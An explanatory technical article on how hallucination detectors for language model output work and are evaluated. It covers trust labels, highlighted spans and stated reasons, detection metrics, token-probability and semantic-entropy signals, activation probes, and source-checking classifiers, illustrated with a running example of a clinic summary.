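# Highlighted passages and stated reasons beside a trust label on language model output

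## What the label, the highlight and the reason each tell the user

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their output reads fluently whether or not it is true, so some developers pass it to a detector, another program that estimates whether the output contains a fault such as an invented fact. The user typically sees only a trust label, a short verdict such as "high trust" or "check this". A system can also mark the doubtful words in the text (a highlight) and add a sentence or two on why it flagged them (a stated reason).

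### Tokens, spans and hallucinations

Language models read and write tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. A span is any continuous stretch of the output, from a single token to several sentences.

An invented or mistaken statement is usually called a hallucination. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a set of tests for detectors that locate such statements, counts both content that is false about the world and content that the available evidence does not support. A statement can easily have one fault without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but contradicts its source. In another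 example from the paper, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that answer is false, though it agrees with the model's training data.

Bang and colleagues would reserve "hallucination" for conflicts with the input or the training data, and treat falsehood about the world as a separate problem. Other researchers define the term differently. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that comparing results across test sets therefore partly means comparing definitions. A supported statement is one that the source backs, so it can still be false if the source is wrong.

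### One sentence about a clinic

Suppose a source document contains the sentence "The clinic opened in 2011 with 40 beds." A model summarizes it as "The clinic opened in 2012 with 40 beds and is the largest in the county."

This output has two faults. "2012" contradicts the source, and "is the largest in the county" has no basis in it. The second claim may well be true; the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that such additions are often accurate.

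A detector gives such an output a fault score, here from 0 to 1, where higher means worse. The designer picks a threshold, and the system shows "low trust" for any score above it. With a score of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, the clinic sentence gets "low trust".

What the number measures differs from detector to detector. Often it is an estimated probability that the output contains a fault. In one method in *HalluScan* (2026), a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) splits the output into claims, and the score is the share of claims that lack support. The clinic sentence makes three claims (the year, the beds and the rank), and two of them lack support, so it scores 0.67. Microsoft offers a detection service that reports a percentage, which its *Quickstart* defines as the proportion of the text that lacks grounding in the source. Counted in words, that is 7 out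 of 15 for the clinic sentence, or 0.47. With a threshold of 0.5, the same faults would give the sentence "low trust" on the count of claims and "high trust" on the count of words.

### Three questions a user may ask

The user may want to know how far to trust the output, where the fault lies, and why the system flagged it. A label speaks only to the matter of how far. In interviews by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, people wanted to know what a confidence rating rested on, and one of them suggested marking the parts that needed checking. Here is the clinic sentence with each addition, with bold type standing in for the highlight:

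| Display | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Label alone | Low trust. The clinic opened in 2012 with 40 beds and is the largest in the county. |
| Label and highlights | Low trust. The clinic opened in **2012** with 40 beds and **is the largest in the county**. |
| Label, highlights and reasons | Low trust. The clinic opened in **2012** with 40 beds and **is the largest in the county**. "2012": the source gives 2011. "Is the largest in the county": nothing in the source compares the clinic with others. |

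With the label alone, the user has to recheck everything, including the bed count, which is right. The highlights narrow the check to two places, but they look alike. The reasons show the user that the two faults need different repairs. The user can correct the year from the source, but the claim about size needs either outside evidence or deletion.

Commercial systems can already return a label, a highlight and a reason. The sample reply in Microsoft's *Text Groundedness Detection Operations* contains a yes-or-no verdict, a percentage, the flagged text with its position and length, and a reason. The reason is optional and requires the developer to connect a GPT model to the service. One example in the documentation resembles the clinic's wrong year. The source gives a product's version as 2.2, the output gives it as 2.1, and Microsoft's correction feature corrects the number.

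A detector that does well on one of these questions may do badly on another. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert a single error into each of a set of medical statements that the evidence supports. This left 295 usable test items in which the location of the error was known. They then checked whether the text that a detector ranked most suspicious overlapped the inserted words. A whole sentence is more likely than a short phrase to overlap the error by chance, so they compared each detector with a random pick among the units of text it ranked.

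The team's earlier detector breaks text into triples of subject, relation and object and checks each one. Developers often promote this design as explainable. The detector came second of five at flagging faulty outputs. Its top pick for the location of the error was right 39.3% of the time, against 36.0% for a random pick, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. For about two errors in five, none of its triples included any of the wrong words, so it could not point to them. A far simpler method, which checks each clause against the evidence, was right 62.0% of the time, against 41.7% for a random pick.

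The inserted errors were neatly contained. When the team examined hallucinations that models had produced on their own, a human expert accepted only 1 of 18 proposed spans, mostly because the outputs had reversed a study's whole conclusion. There may be no right place to highlight an error like that, so the stated reason has to explain it.

### Measuring a detector and its users

Suppose a detector highlights the ten words "with 40 beds and is the largest in the county", and six of them belong to a fault.

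Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty: 6 of 10, or 0.6. Recall is the share of faulty items that the detector flags: 6 of 7, or 0.86. The false positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags by mistake: 4 of 8, or 0.5. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one figure, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score here is 0.71. Both this score and the recall look respectable even though the detector missed "2012", the only outright contradiction in the sentence. This happens because counting by word gives a long fault more weight than a short one.

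The same arithmetic works on tokens. The detector in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) scores every token between 0 and 1, flags those above 0.5, and joins neighboring flagged tokens into spans, which is roughly what a highlighting display needs.

Huang and Lane tested five span detectors on 6,461 outputs from six kinds of task. The best had an overall F1 of 0.52. It scored 0.87 on questions with a supplied passage, the kind of material it had trained on, and 0.37 on open questions without one. GPT-5-mini, prompted without special training, scored 0.50 overall, and its scores varied much less across tasks. It is a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might well do better. Some of the shortfall also comes from the human annotations, which contain errors and leave it unclear where a faulty span begins and ends.

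All these figures depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty output scores above a randomly chosen sound one. If two faulty outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the faulty output scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

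AUC depends only on how the scores rank the outputs. Halving every score leaves AUC unchanged, but the scores no longer work as probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If 100 outputs each have a score of 0.8, about 80 should be faulty. If only 50 are, the detector overstates the risk.

The remaining measures describe people. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, under-reliance is rejecting right output, and appropriate reliance is accepting right output and rejecting wrong output. If a user accepts 12 of 20 wrong answers and rejects 8 of 80 right ones, their over-reliance rate is 60% and their under-reliance rate is 10%. These terms describe behavior. For the matching attitudes, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) uses "overtrust" and "undertrust", with "calibrated trust" for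 an attitude that fits what the system can do. Calibrated trust is unrelated to the calibration of a detector's scores.

### Wrong words, and words that moved the score

A highlight on "2012" can mean that the word is wrong or that it raised the fault score, and either can be true without the other.

Imagine a detector that gives the whole clinic output 0.80. Correct "2012" to "2011" and the score barely changes, to 0.78. Cut "and is the largest in the county" and it drops to 0.45. Cut "with 40 beds", which is perfectly accurate, and it drops to 0.60. The words then sort like this:

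| | Moved the score | Hardly moved the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unsupported | "is the largest in the county" | "2012" |
| Supported | "with 40 beds" | "The clinic opened" |

The numbers are invented, but real detectors give reason to expect both of the awkward cases.

Even supported words can move the score, because an accurate clause makes an output longer and some scores follow length closely. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the correlation between answer length and the score from Eigenscore, a detector that compares several answers to the same question through the model's internal states. The correlation was 0.83 for one model and 0.89 for another, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Wrong answers in the data also tended to be longer, so part of the correlation could reflect real errors. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) avoids that problem by using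 passages rewritten to change their length but keep their meaning. Judge models still tended to give the short versions lower scores, although they were rating relevance to a search query, not looking for faults. By contrast, the language-model scorer of test responses in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) was largely unaffected by meaningless padding.

Grammar can have a similar effect. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recounts how a well-known probe's accuracy fell to chance when researchers negated the test sentences. The probe may have been detecting something like "true and contains no negation". With a probe like that, the word "not" could raise the score of a correct sentence.

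Wrong words that don't affect the score are at least as easy to find. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) tested token-level signals of the model's uncertainty on hallucinated spans, whose median length was six to eight tokens. The signals detected the first token of a span with an AUC near 0.8, but barely distinguished later tokens from text that wasn't hallucinated. A possible reason is that the first wrong words make the next ones easy to predict. In the clinic sentence, a model may be uncertain about "largest", but once it has written "is the largest in the", "county" is an easy continuation.

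*Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* (2021) started from programs that score the quality of a whole translation, and hypothesized that those scores depend on the translation errors. If so, the words that influence a score would mostly be the wrong ones, and tracing the score back to them would find the errors without paying bilingual experts to label individual words. This works to the extent that the program bases its score on the errors.

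The same distinction applies to stated reasons. A faithful explanation is a highlight or reason that reports what influenced the detector's score. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts this with a plausible explanation, which is one that people find convincing. "The source gives 2011" is plausible and correct, but it is an unfaithful explanation of the imaginary detector's score above because the year had almost no influence on it.

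Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show that highlights can be useful without being faithful. It highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany right answers, but every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its decision. So an experiment in which highlights help people does not establish that the highlights are faithful. Faithfulness is also hard to test directly, because nobody can observe a model's decision process as such. Researchers rely instead on indirect tests, which can disagree across tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). A convincing reason is also risky because added text explanations can lead people to over-rely on a system, according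 to *The Performance--Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026).

The better kind of highlight depends on the reader. Someone editing the clinic summary needs to see which words are wrong. A developer who wants to know why the detector keeps flagging sound summaries needs to see which words moved the score, especially the accurate ones. If the display does not make clear which kind of highlight it shows, the editor may well delete "with 40 beds", which is accurate, and leave "2012", which is wrong.

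## Locating doubtful words from the model's own signals

Someone editing the clinic summary may have no source document to check it against. They can still use evidence from the model that wrote it, namely the probability it assigned to each token, its answers when asked the question again, and the activations it computed while writing. An editor can use this evidence to flag "2012" as doubtful, but not to establish that the right year is 2011.

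| Signal | Smallest thing it can point at | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | A token | Almost none | Token probabilities (for entropy, those of the alternatives too) |
| Asking the model about its own text | A sentence | A short reply per sentence | Text only |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Usually a sentence or the whole answer | Several more answers | Text only |
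| Semantic entropy at a chosen place | A span that someone has already picked out | About ten short continuations per span | Ability to restart the model mid-answer |
| Token-level probe | A token | Almost none after training, but labeled training data are expensive | Internal activations |

### Token probability and entropy

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The simplest detector flags the tokens to which the model gave a low probability. Some researchers report this as perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by its probability. Entropy takes in the alternatives as well:

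H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

Suppose that each word of the clinic summary is one token, and that the model had these options at three places (the numbers are invented):

| Word written | Options | Probability of the word | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
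| "opened" | opened, started, launched, began: 0.25 each | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| "2012" | 2012: 0.60; 2011: 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| "is" (the largest) | is, employs, serves, offers: 0.25 each | 0.25 | 1.39 |

A display that highlights improbable words would mark "opened" and "is" before "2012", although "2012" is the only wrong word of the three and the only one whose alternatives contradict it. "Opened" has a low probability because four verbs with the same meaning here would fit equally well. "Is" has a low probability because the model could have gone on to the clinic's staff, patients or services instead, which has no bearing on whether the clinic is the largest in the county.

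*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates these three kinds of uncertainty (how to word a claim, which claim to make next, and what the fact is) and argues that the first two only add noise to a fact-check. Its method, claim-conditioned probability, is meant to remove them. In the clinic example, it would treat the four verbs as one option and ignore the alternatives to "is" that change the subject, leaving the split between 2012 and 2011. The method needs a program to identify which alternatives mean the same thing.

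Such corrections don't help when the model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.98. How often that happens seems to depend heavily on the material. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested entropy as a detector on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The AUC was 0.84 on short trivia answers and 0.71 on long, detailed ones. The trivia test was fairly easy because it included only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. In *PARALLAX* (2026), token probabilities barely separated good responses from bad, with an AUC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 0.51 on RAGTruth, a set of document-based answers with unsupported words marked by people.

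The RAGTruth figure understates how useful the signal is for highlighting, because it averages over a whole response, where a few improbable tokens are lost among hundreds of ordinary ones. The signal is much stronger at the first token of a hallucinated span, as *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* found, but it fades as the error continues. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) found that a token in RAGTruth is hallucinated 90% of the time when the token before it was hallucinated, and 0.6% of the time when it was not.

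A detector can use this by reading the tokens in sequence, so that strong evidence at one token raises the scores of its neighbors. Itkin used a small recurrent network with text features, a comparison with the source document and token probabilities. Its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 for a simple classifier that scores each token separately. But its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only about 0.24. Fewer than 6% of the tokens in RAGTruth are hallucinated, so a modest false alarm rate produces more wrong highlights than right ones.

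A model's provider may also limit access to token probabilities. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, requested the five most probable candidates for each token from several commercial models, but GPT-5.4 returned only one. One candidate is enough for a token's probability but not for a useful entropy. Itkin avoids relying on the original model's probabilities by running TinyLlama, a small open model, over the finished text. The probabilities are then TinyLlama's, and it may never have learned facts that the larger model gets right.

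### Asking again

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy makes this precise by grouping the answers by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

Here p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If ten answers to "When did the clinic open?" give 2012 six times, 2011 three times and 2010 once, the semantic entropy is 0.90. "In 2012" and "It opened in 2012" belong to the same group, so differences in wording no longer count as doubt. If all ten answers give 2012, the semantic entropy is zero, even if 2012 is wrong.

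Pawar and colleagues found that this blind spot can be very large. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of the questions that a model answered wrongly. Part of the blind spot comes from the grouping rather than the model. The team grouped answers using a fixed similarity cutoff, which can put long answers together even if they differ in a detail. For GPT-5.4 on financial summaries, standard semantic entropy did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.49), while a measure that kept the degrees of similarity between the same answers reached 0.75.

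Neither version shows which words are doubtful. The score describes a set of answers, and the words of one answer have no fixed counterparts in the others. The second answer may mention the beds first, and the third may leave them out. SelfCheckGPT, a well-known method of this type, compares each sentence of the output with the other samples, so it can't pinpoint an error within a sentence, as Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) point out in *External Observers May See More Clearly*. It would flag the whole clinic sentence, including the bed count.

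Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to spans so that they could compare it with their own method. For each name, date or other detail in an answer, they cut the text off just before it, had the model continue ten times, and computed the entropy of the continuations. This can score a detail only after something else has picked it out. It would also take at least 130 continuations for a typical answer, since *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports a median of 13 or 14 marked details in answers of this kind, depending on the model. Differences in subject matter are also still a problem. Ten continuations of "The clinic opened in" would mostly be years, but ten continuations of "with 40 beds and" could be about ten different things, all of them true.

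Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) report in *Grounding Probes* that even ordinary repeated sampling costs five to ten times as much as generating one answer. The extra spending doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that repeated sampling was more competitive on reasoning and programming tasks than on question answering, where cheaper signals often did as well.

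Asking the model whether a sentence it wrote contains a hallucination takes fewer resources. Obeso and colleagues tried this with two Llama models. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Both models date from 2024 and the larger one did better, so current models may well improve on these results.

### A probe that scores every token

Obeso and colleagues wanted a detector that scores each token while the model is still writing. They trained it to find invented entities, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations, because an entity occupies a definite stretch of text. Checking a broader claim usually requires restating it first, and the restatement no longer lines up with the original tokens.

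Training required long answers with the invented entities marked. The team collected more than 20,000 questions that call for detailed answers, on subjects such as medicine, law and biography, and had language models answer a large sample of them. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, picked out the entities in each answer and labeled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The team treated entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated. Each token in a hallucinated entity gets the label 1, and all other tokens, including those outside any entity, get 0.

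The probe itself is very simple. At a layer about 95% of the way through the network, the model represents token i as a long list of numbers, hᵢ. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A total of 1.4 gives a probability of 0.80 that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity, and a total of −1.4 gives 0.20. The model already computes hᵢ to write the text, so the probe adds almost no computation.

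Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, usually binary cross-entropy (BCE), which is −ln p for an item whose label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) for an item whose label is 0. Applying BCE to each token separately causes trouble because a labeled span is often longer than the error in it. The paper's example is "born in 2002", where perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong. Suppose a probe gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. These scores are close to ideal for a highlight, but the token penalties are 2.30, 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, so 98% of the total comes from the three correct tokens. Training on this penalty would push up the scores for "born" and "in", which occur in many true sentences.

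The team therefore added a term that looks only at the highest score in each span:

Loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

In the first sum, i runs over all tokens, yᵢ is the token's label, and the weight aᵢ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary text would otherwise dominate the sum. In the second sum, s runs over the labeled spans. For "born in 2002", the second term is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and the probe can still give "born" and "in" low scores. If the date is right, the same term keeps all four scores down, since even the highest must be low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the token terms dominate at first and give the probe plenty to learn from, and the span term later concentrates the score on the most informative token.

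In testing, too, an entity's score is that of its highest token. The results for Llama-3.3-70B were as follows (AUC):

| | Long answers | Medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Adapters are small sets of extra weights inserted into the model and trained together with the probe. They improve detection but, unlike a linear probe alone, also change what the model writes. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained without any constraint cut the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. With a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities, the score was 71.2% and detection was almost as good.

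A probe with an AUC of 0.90 can still produce many false highlights. At a threshold that flags 10% of sound entities, the better probe flagged 72% of the hallucinated ones in long answers. In an answer with 14 entities, four of them invented, it would highlight about three of the invented entities and one sound one. If only one of the 14 were invented, false highlights would outnumber correct ones on average.

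The team also used the probe to stop the model and substitute "I don't know" whenever a token scored above 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, wrong answers from Llama-3.3-70B fell from about 55 per 100 questions to 9, but right answers also fell, from 21 to 10. The team considers the method still too unreliable for practical use.

The test is also easier than a real display would be. It scores only the entities that Claude had marked, so a probe is not penalized for giving high scores to the words between them. A live system has no such marks and must decide where each highlight begins and ends. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) split the job between two probes on Google's Gemma-3-12B. One marks the entities by predicting whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, and the other estimates whether a marked entity is hallucinated.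 The researchers found the two steps critical for catching hallucinations reliably.

Focusing on entities also leaves out a good deal. In the clinic sentence, "2012" is an entity but "is the largest in the county" is not, at least not in the ordinary sense. Many errors connect real things wrongly, such as giving the wrong year for a real scientist joining a real academy. Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, so the probes have had some exposure to them. Because the labels come from the web, they concern whether a claim is true in the world, not whether it agrees with a source document.

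### What noisy labels do to a highlight

Obeso and colleagues audited the probe's training labels in two ways. In one, a person checked 50 randomly chosen entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample was so small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

For the other check, the team took passages from Wikipedia, had a language model rephrase them, and inserted 904 errors. The labeling process caught 729 of these, or 80.6%. Claude gave the right label whenever it picked out a span containing an inserted error, so the missed errors were all in text it never picked out. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it picked out from unaltered text. The team suspects that the process does worse on ordinary model output, since facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

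At that rate, a probe that reproduced its labels perfectly would falsely flag about two entities in an answer with 13 or 14 entities and no errors. Real probes don't copy labels one by one, and random labeling mistakes should partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but systematic ones will not. Claude was instructed to choose "Insufficient Information" for obscure claims that it couldn't confirm, and the team then counted these as hallucinations. A probe can learn from this to flag obscure facts as false. The test labels come from the same process, so these flags would count as correct, and the AUC would overstate the highlights' accuracy.

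A highlight from such a probe is therefore a reason to check the passage, not proof that it is wrong. Missed errors are labeled as sound text in the training data, but they carry only the low weight of ordinary text, so they do little to keep the probe from flagging similar errors elsewhere.

### Larger probes and finer targets

Obeso's probe can only add up weighted activations. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced it with a small neural network, which can also respond to combinations of activations. On long answers from Qwen2.5-7B, they report an AUC of 0.95, against 0.90 for a linear probe. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's columns for AUC and accuracy are identical to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different measures. Recall at a 10% false positive rate, which matters more for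 highlighting, rose only from 0.69 to 0.70.

Researchers disagree about whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues that simple probes suffice because hallucination mostly moves the activations in one fixed direction. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) tested that view on three small models in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. Their neural probes beat the best linear ones by 0.05 to 0.10 on familiar data. The neural probe lost on only one unfamiliar pairing of model and dataset, where a very crude linear probe won by a wide margin.

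Gupta and Buscaldi tried to detect the exact token at which a hallucination begins. On output from a small model, SmolLM2, their simplest probe had an AUC of 0.90. This figure makes the probe look more accurate than it was in practice, because only 2.4% of the tokens were starting points. Of the tokens the probe marked, 32% were starting points, and it found 39% of all the true ones. Some of the errors may be near misses, since the scoring gives no credit for marking a token one position away.

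Many probes can't identify which words are doubtful. The one in *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reads the model's activations just before the answer begins and averages scores from all the layers into a single number. That number can support a trust label or a decision not to answer, but it can't be used to highlight words because none have been written yet.

### New models and new subjects

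A probe needs activations, and companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide them. One solution is to run the finished text through an open model and probe that model instead. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC when used on another model's output. Errors by larger models were harder to catch, perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge to judge them. Gupta and Buscaldi found cases in which an outside model located the start of a hallucination at least as well as the model that wrote it, sometimes when the outside model was smaller.

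Rathmayr and colleagues built their detector around this idea. An open model reads the source document, the question and the response, and a linear probe on its activations scores the response as a whole. Leaving a model's output out of the training data lowered AUC by about 0.02. The probe scored 0.88 to 0.89, while asking the same open model for a verdict scored 0.42 to 0.73. The activations evidently contain information that doesn't appear in the model's stated answer. However, the probe averages the activations over all tokens of the response, which discards their positions.

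Changing the subject matter or the type of question hurts detection more than changing the model. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on short trivia answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers. Their good result on medical answers is weak evidence that detectors transfer between subjects, because the training questions already covered medicine. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested detectors based on individual neurons in six subject areas and five models. Detectors trained in one area consistently did worse in the others, and the paper concludes that different areas involve different neurons.

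A probe can fail this way when it learns something that merely accompanies errors in its training data, such as the length of the answer. To prevent this, Bhandari and colleagues add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to predict whether the added word fits. Half of the wrong answers get "True" and half get "False", as do the right ones, so length alone doesn't help the probe. On Google's Gemma-2-2b, the AUC of a conventional probe trained on trivia fell from 0.77 to 0.54 on PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things, while the new probe's fell from 0.76 to 0.65, which is still poor. The two probes also read different tokens, so the new training labels may not account for the whole difference. Since the new probe reads only the added word, it gives one score for the whole answer.

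Benchmarks give conflicting results on which whole-answer probes work. MIND was among the best methods that Li and colleagues tested, but it scored near chance in *PARALLAX*. SAPLMA, a simple classifier from 2023 trained on labeled statements, worked in both. Li and colleagues also found that access to activations raises the best achievable score but doesn't guarantee a better one. For one small Llama model, methods that use activations scored slightly lower on average than methods that use only text.

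A change in how common errors are may harm a highlighting display as much as a change of subject. Huang and Lane found that span detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data. By Itkin's count, 53% of the tokens in the English part of PsiloQA, a popular training set, are hallucinated. A detector trained on PsiloQA marked far too much text when Huang and Lane ran it on mostly sound answers. They recommend training data that include enough examples of the rare kinds of error but also reflect how often errors occur in actual use.

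## Locating unsupported words by checking against sources

If the editor of the clinic summary has the source document, a detector can compare the two and show that "2012" contradicts the source.

Developers locate unsupported words in two main ways. A token classifier reads the source and the output together and labels each output token as supported or not. It is fast and identifies the words directly. A claim-checking pipeline splits the output into separate claims, looks for evidence on each one, and judges whether the evidence supports the claim. It can search beyond the supplied document and show the evidence it used, but it then has to match each claim to the words in the output.

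### Training data with the unsupported words marked

A token classifier learns from outputs in which someone has marked the unsupported words. To build the most widely used set, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected 17,790 responses from six language models. The models answered questions from retrieved passages, summarized news articles, or described restaurants and bars from structured data. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system first fetches relevant documents and then has the model answer from them.)

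Annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar fields marked each unsupported span and sorted it into one of four types: evident conflict with the source, subtle conflict, evident baseless information or subtle baseless information. "2012" would be an evident conflict, and "is the largest in the county" would be baseless information. RAGTruth counts this baseless claim as a fault even if the clinic really is the largest, but spans that may be true carry an extra tag so that developers can exclude them. Another tag marks claims about fields left blank in the source. If a restaurant's record has no entry for outdoor seating and the model writes that there is none, RAGTruth counts the claim as baseless.

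A detector trained on RAGTruth learns mostly from mistakes in descriptions of businesses, which account for 35% of the responses but 65% of the marked spans. These mistakes come mostly from models far weaker than current ones. All six models date from 2023, and GPT-4, the most reliable of them, produced only 485 of the 14,289 spans. The spans are fairly short. Itkin found that the median is five tokens, about one span in ten is a single token, and a similar share are longer than twenty.

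*CORTEX* (2026) still described RAGTruth as the only public RAG benchmark with human-marked spans fine enough to test detection token by token. The paper also uses HalluRAG, a dataset in which GPT-4o labeled whole sentences, and treats every token of a flagged sentence as hallucinated. Labels like these would teach a detector that supported words in a flagged sentence, such as "with 40 beds", are unsupported.

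Marking spans by hand is expensive, partly because most text is sound, so newer training sets tend to rely on language models. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) start from correct answers and insert small errors, so they know the position of every wrong character. Their data cover code and the output of software tools as well as documents. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) has a language model write wrong answers with the tokens already labeled, and extends detectors of this kind to Danish and Icelandic.

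Niu and colleagues warn that artificial errors can differ substantially from those models make on their own. The labels marking where the artificial errors occur may also be wrong. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a detector on errors written by a small model, and reports that small models struggle to both invent a false claim and mark its position correctly. It therefore trains the detector only on whether an output contains a hallucination, without span labels.

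### How a token classifier works

LettuceDetect is a detector that anyone can download. Kovács and Recski (2025) built it on ModernBERT, an encoder, which is a model that processes text but does not generate any. An encoder processes the whole input at once, so its score for "2012" can depend on the words after it as well as those before.

1. The program joins the source, the user's question and the output into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens.
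2. ModernBERT represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text, including the source.
3. A small classifier converts each output token's numbers into a probability that the token is unsupported.
4. The program flags the tokens that score above 0.5 and joins neighboring ones into spans.

In training, only the output tokens count toward the penalty. The source tokens are there to be compared with, and nobody has labeled them.

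Suppose the classifier scores "2012" at 0.90 and the words of "is the largest in the county" at 0.40, 0.60, 0.90, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.80. The display would highlight "2012", "the largest" and "the county", leaving a gap at "in". A developer could close such gaps with a rule or by lowering the threshold. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) sets aside 1,000 labeled examples just for choosing the threshold.

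The larger version of LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters (learned weights), far fewer than a modern language model, and can check 30 to 60 outputs a second on a single graphics processor. Its input limit is long enough for every example in RAGTruth, the longest of which has 2,632 tokens, while many older encoders accept only 512 tokens. For one of the signals in the fusion detector, Itkin had to cut each source to 400 words, so a sentence that relies on later text would look unsupported.

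The classifier outputs only a probability for each token. Kovács and Recski trained it without RAGTruth's four types, so "2012" and "is the largest in the county" get the same kind of flag. The classifier also does not identify the source passage that is relevant to the flagged words. RAGTruth offers little help with this because it does not link the words of an output to the matching words in its source.

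### Checking one claim at a time

A claim-checking pipeline supplies the evidence. FActScore and SAFE are two well-known examples, both designed for long answers. A language model first rewrites the output as a list of simple statements. For each one, the system retrieves evidence from a supplied document, an encyclopedia or the web, and a judge model decides whether the evidence backs the statement. The clinic sentence would come out like this:

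| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic opened in 2012. | "The clinic opened in 2011 with 40 beds." | Contradicted |
| The clinic opened with 40 beds. | "The clinic opened in 2011 with 40 beds." | Supported |
| The clinic is the largest in the county. | None found | Unsupported |

Checking claims against sources is slow. A single sentence can yield tens of claims, as Obeso and colleagues point out, and each may take several searches and several calls to a language model. A true claim also looks unsupported if the system fails to find the right page.

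The remaining step is to highlight words in the output, which is harder because the claims have been rewritten. In the original sentence, "is the largest in the county" has no subject of its own. The rewriting adds one, because nobody can check a claim without knowing what it is about. But "The clinic is the largest in the county" is not a continuous stretch of the output, so a program can't locate it by searching for those exact words. In a longer text, the rewriting may also replace "it" with a name from three sentences earlier, or merge details from two places.

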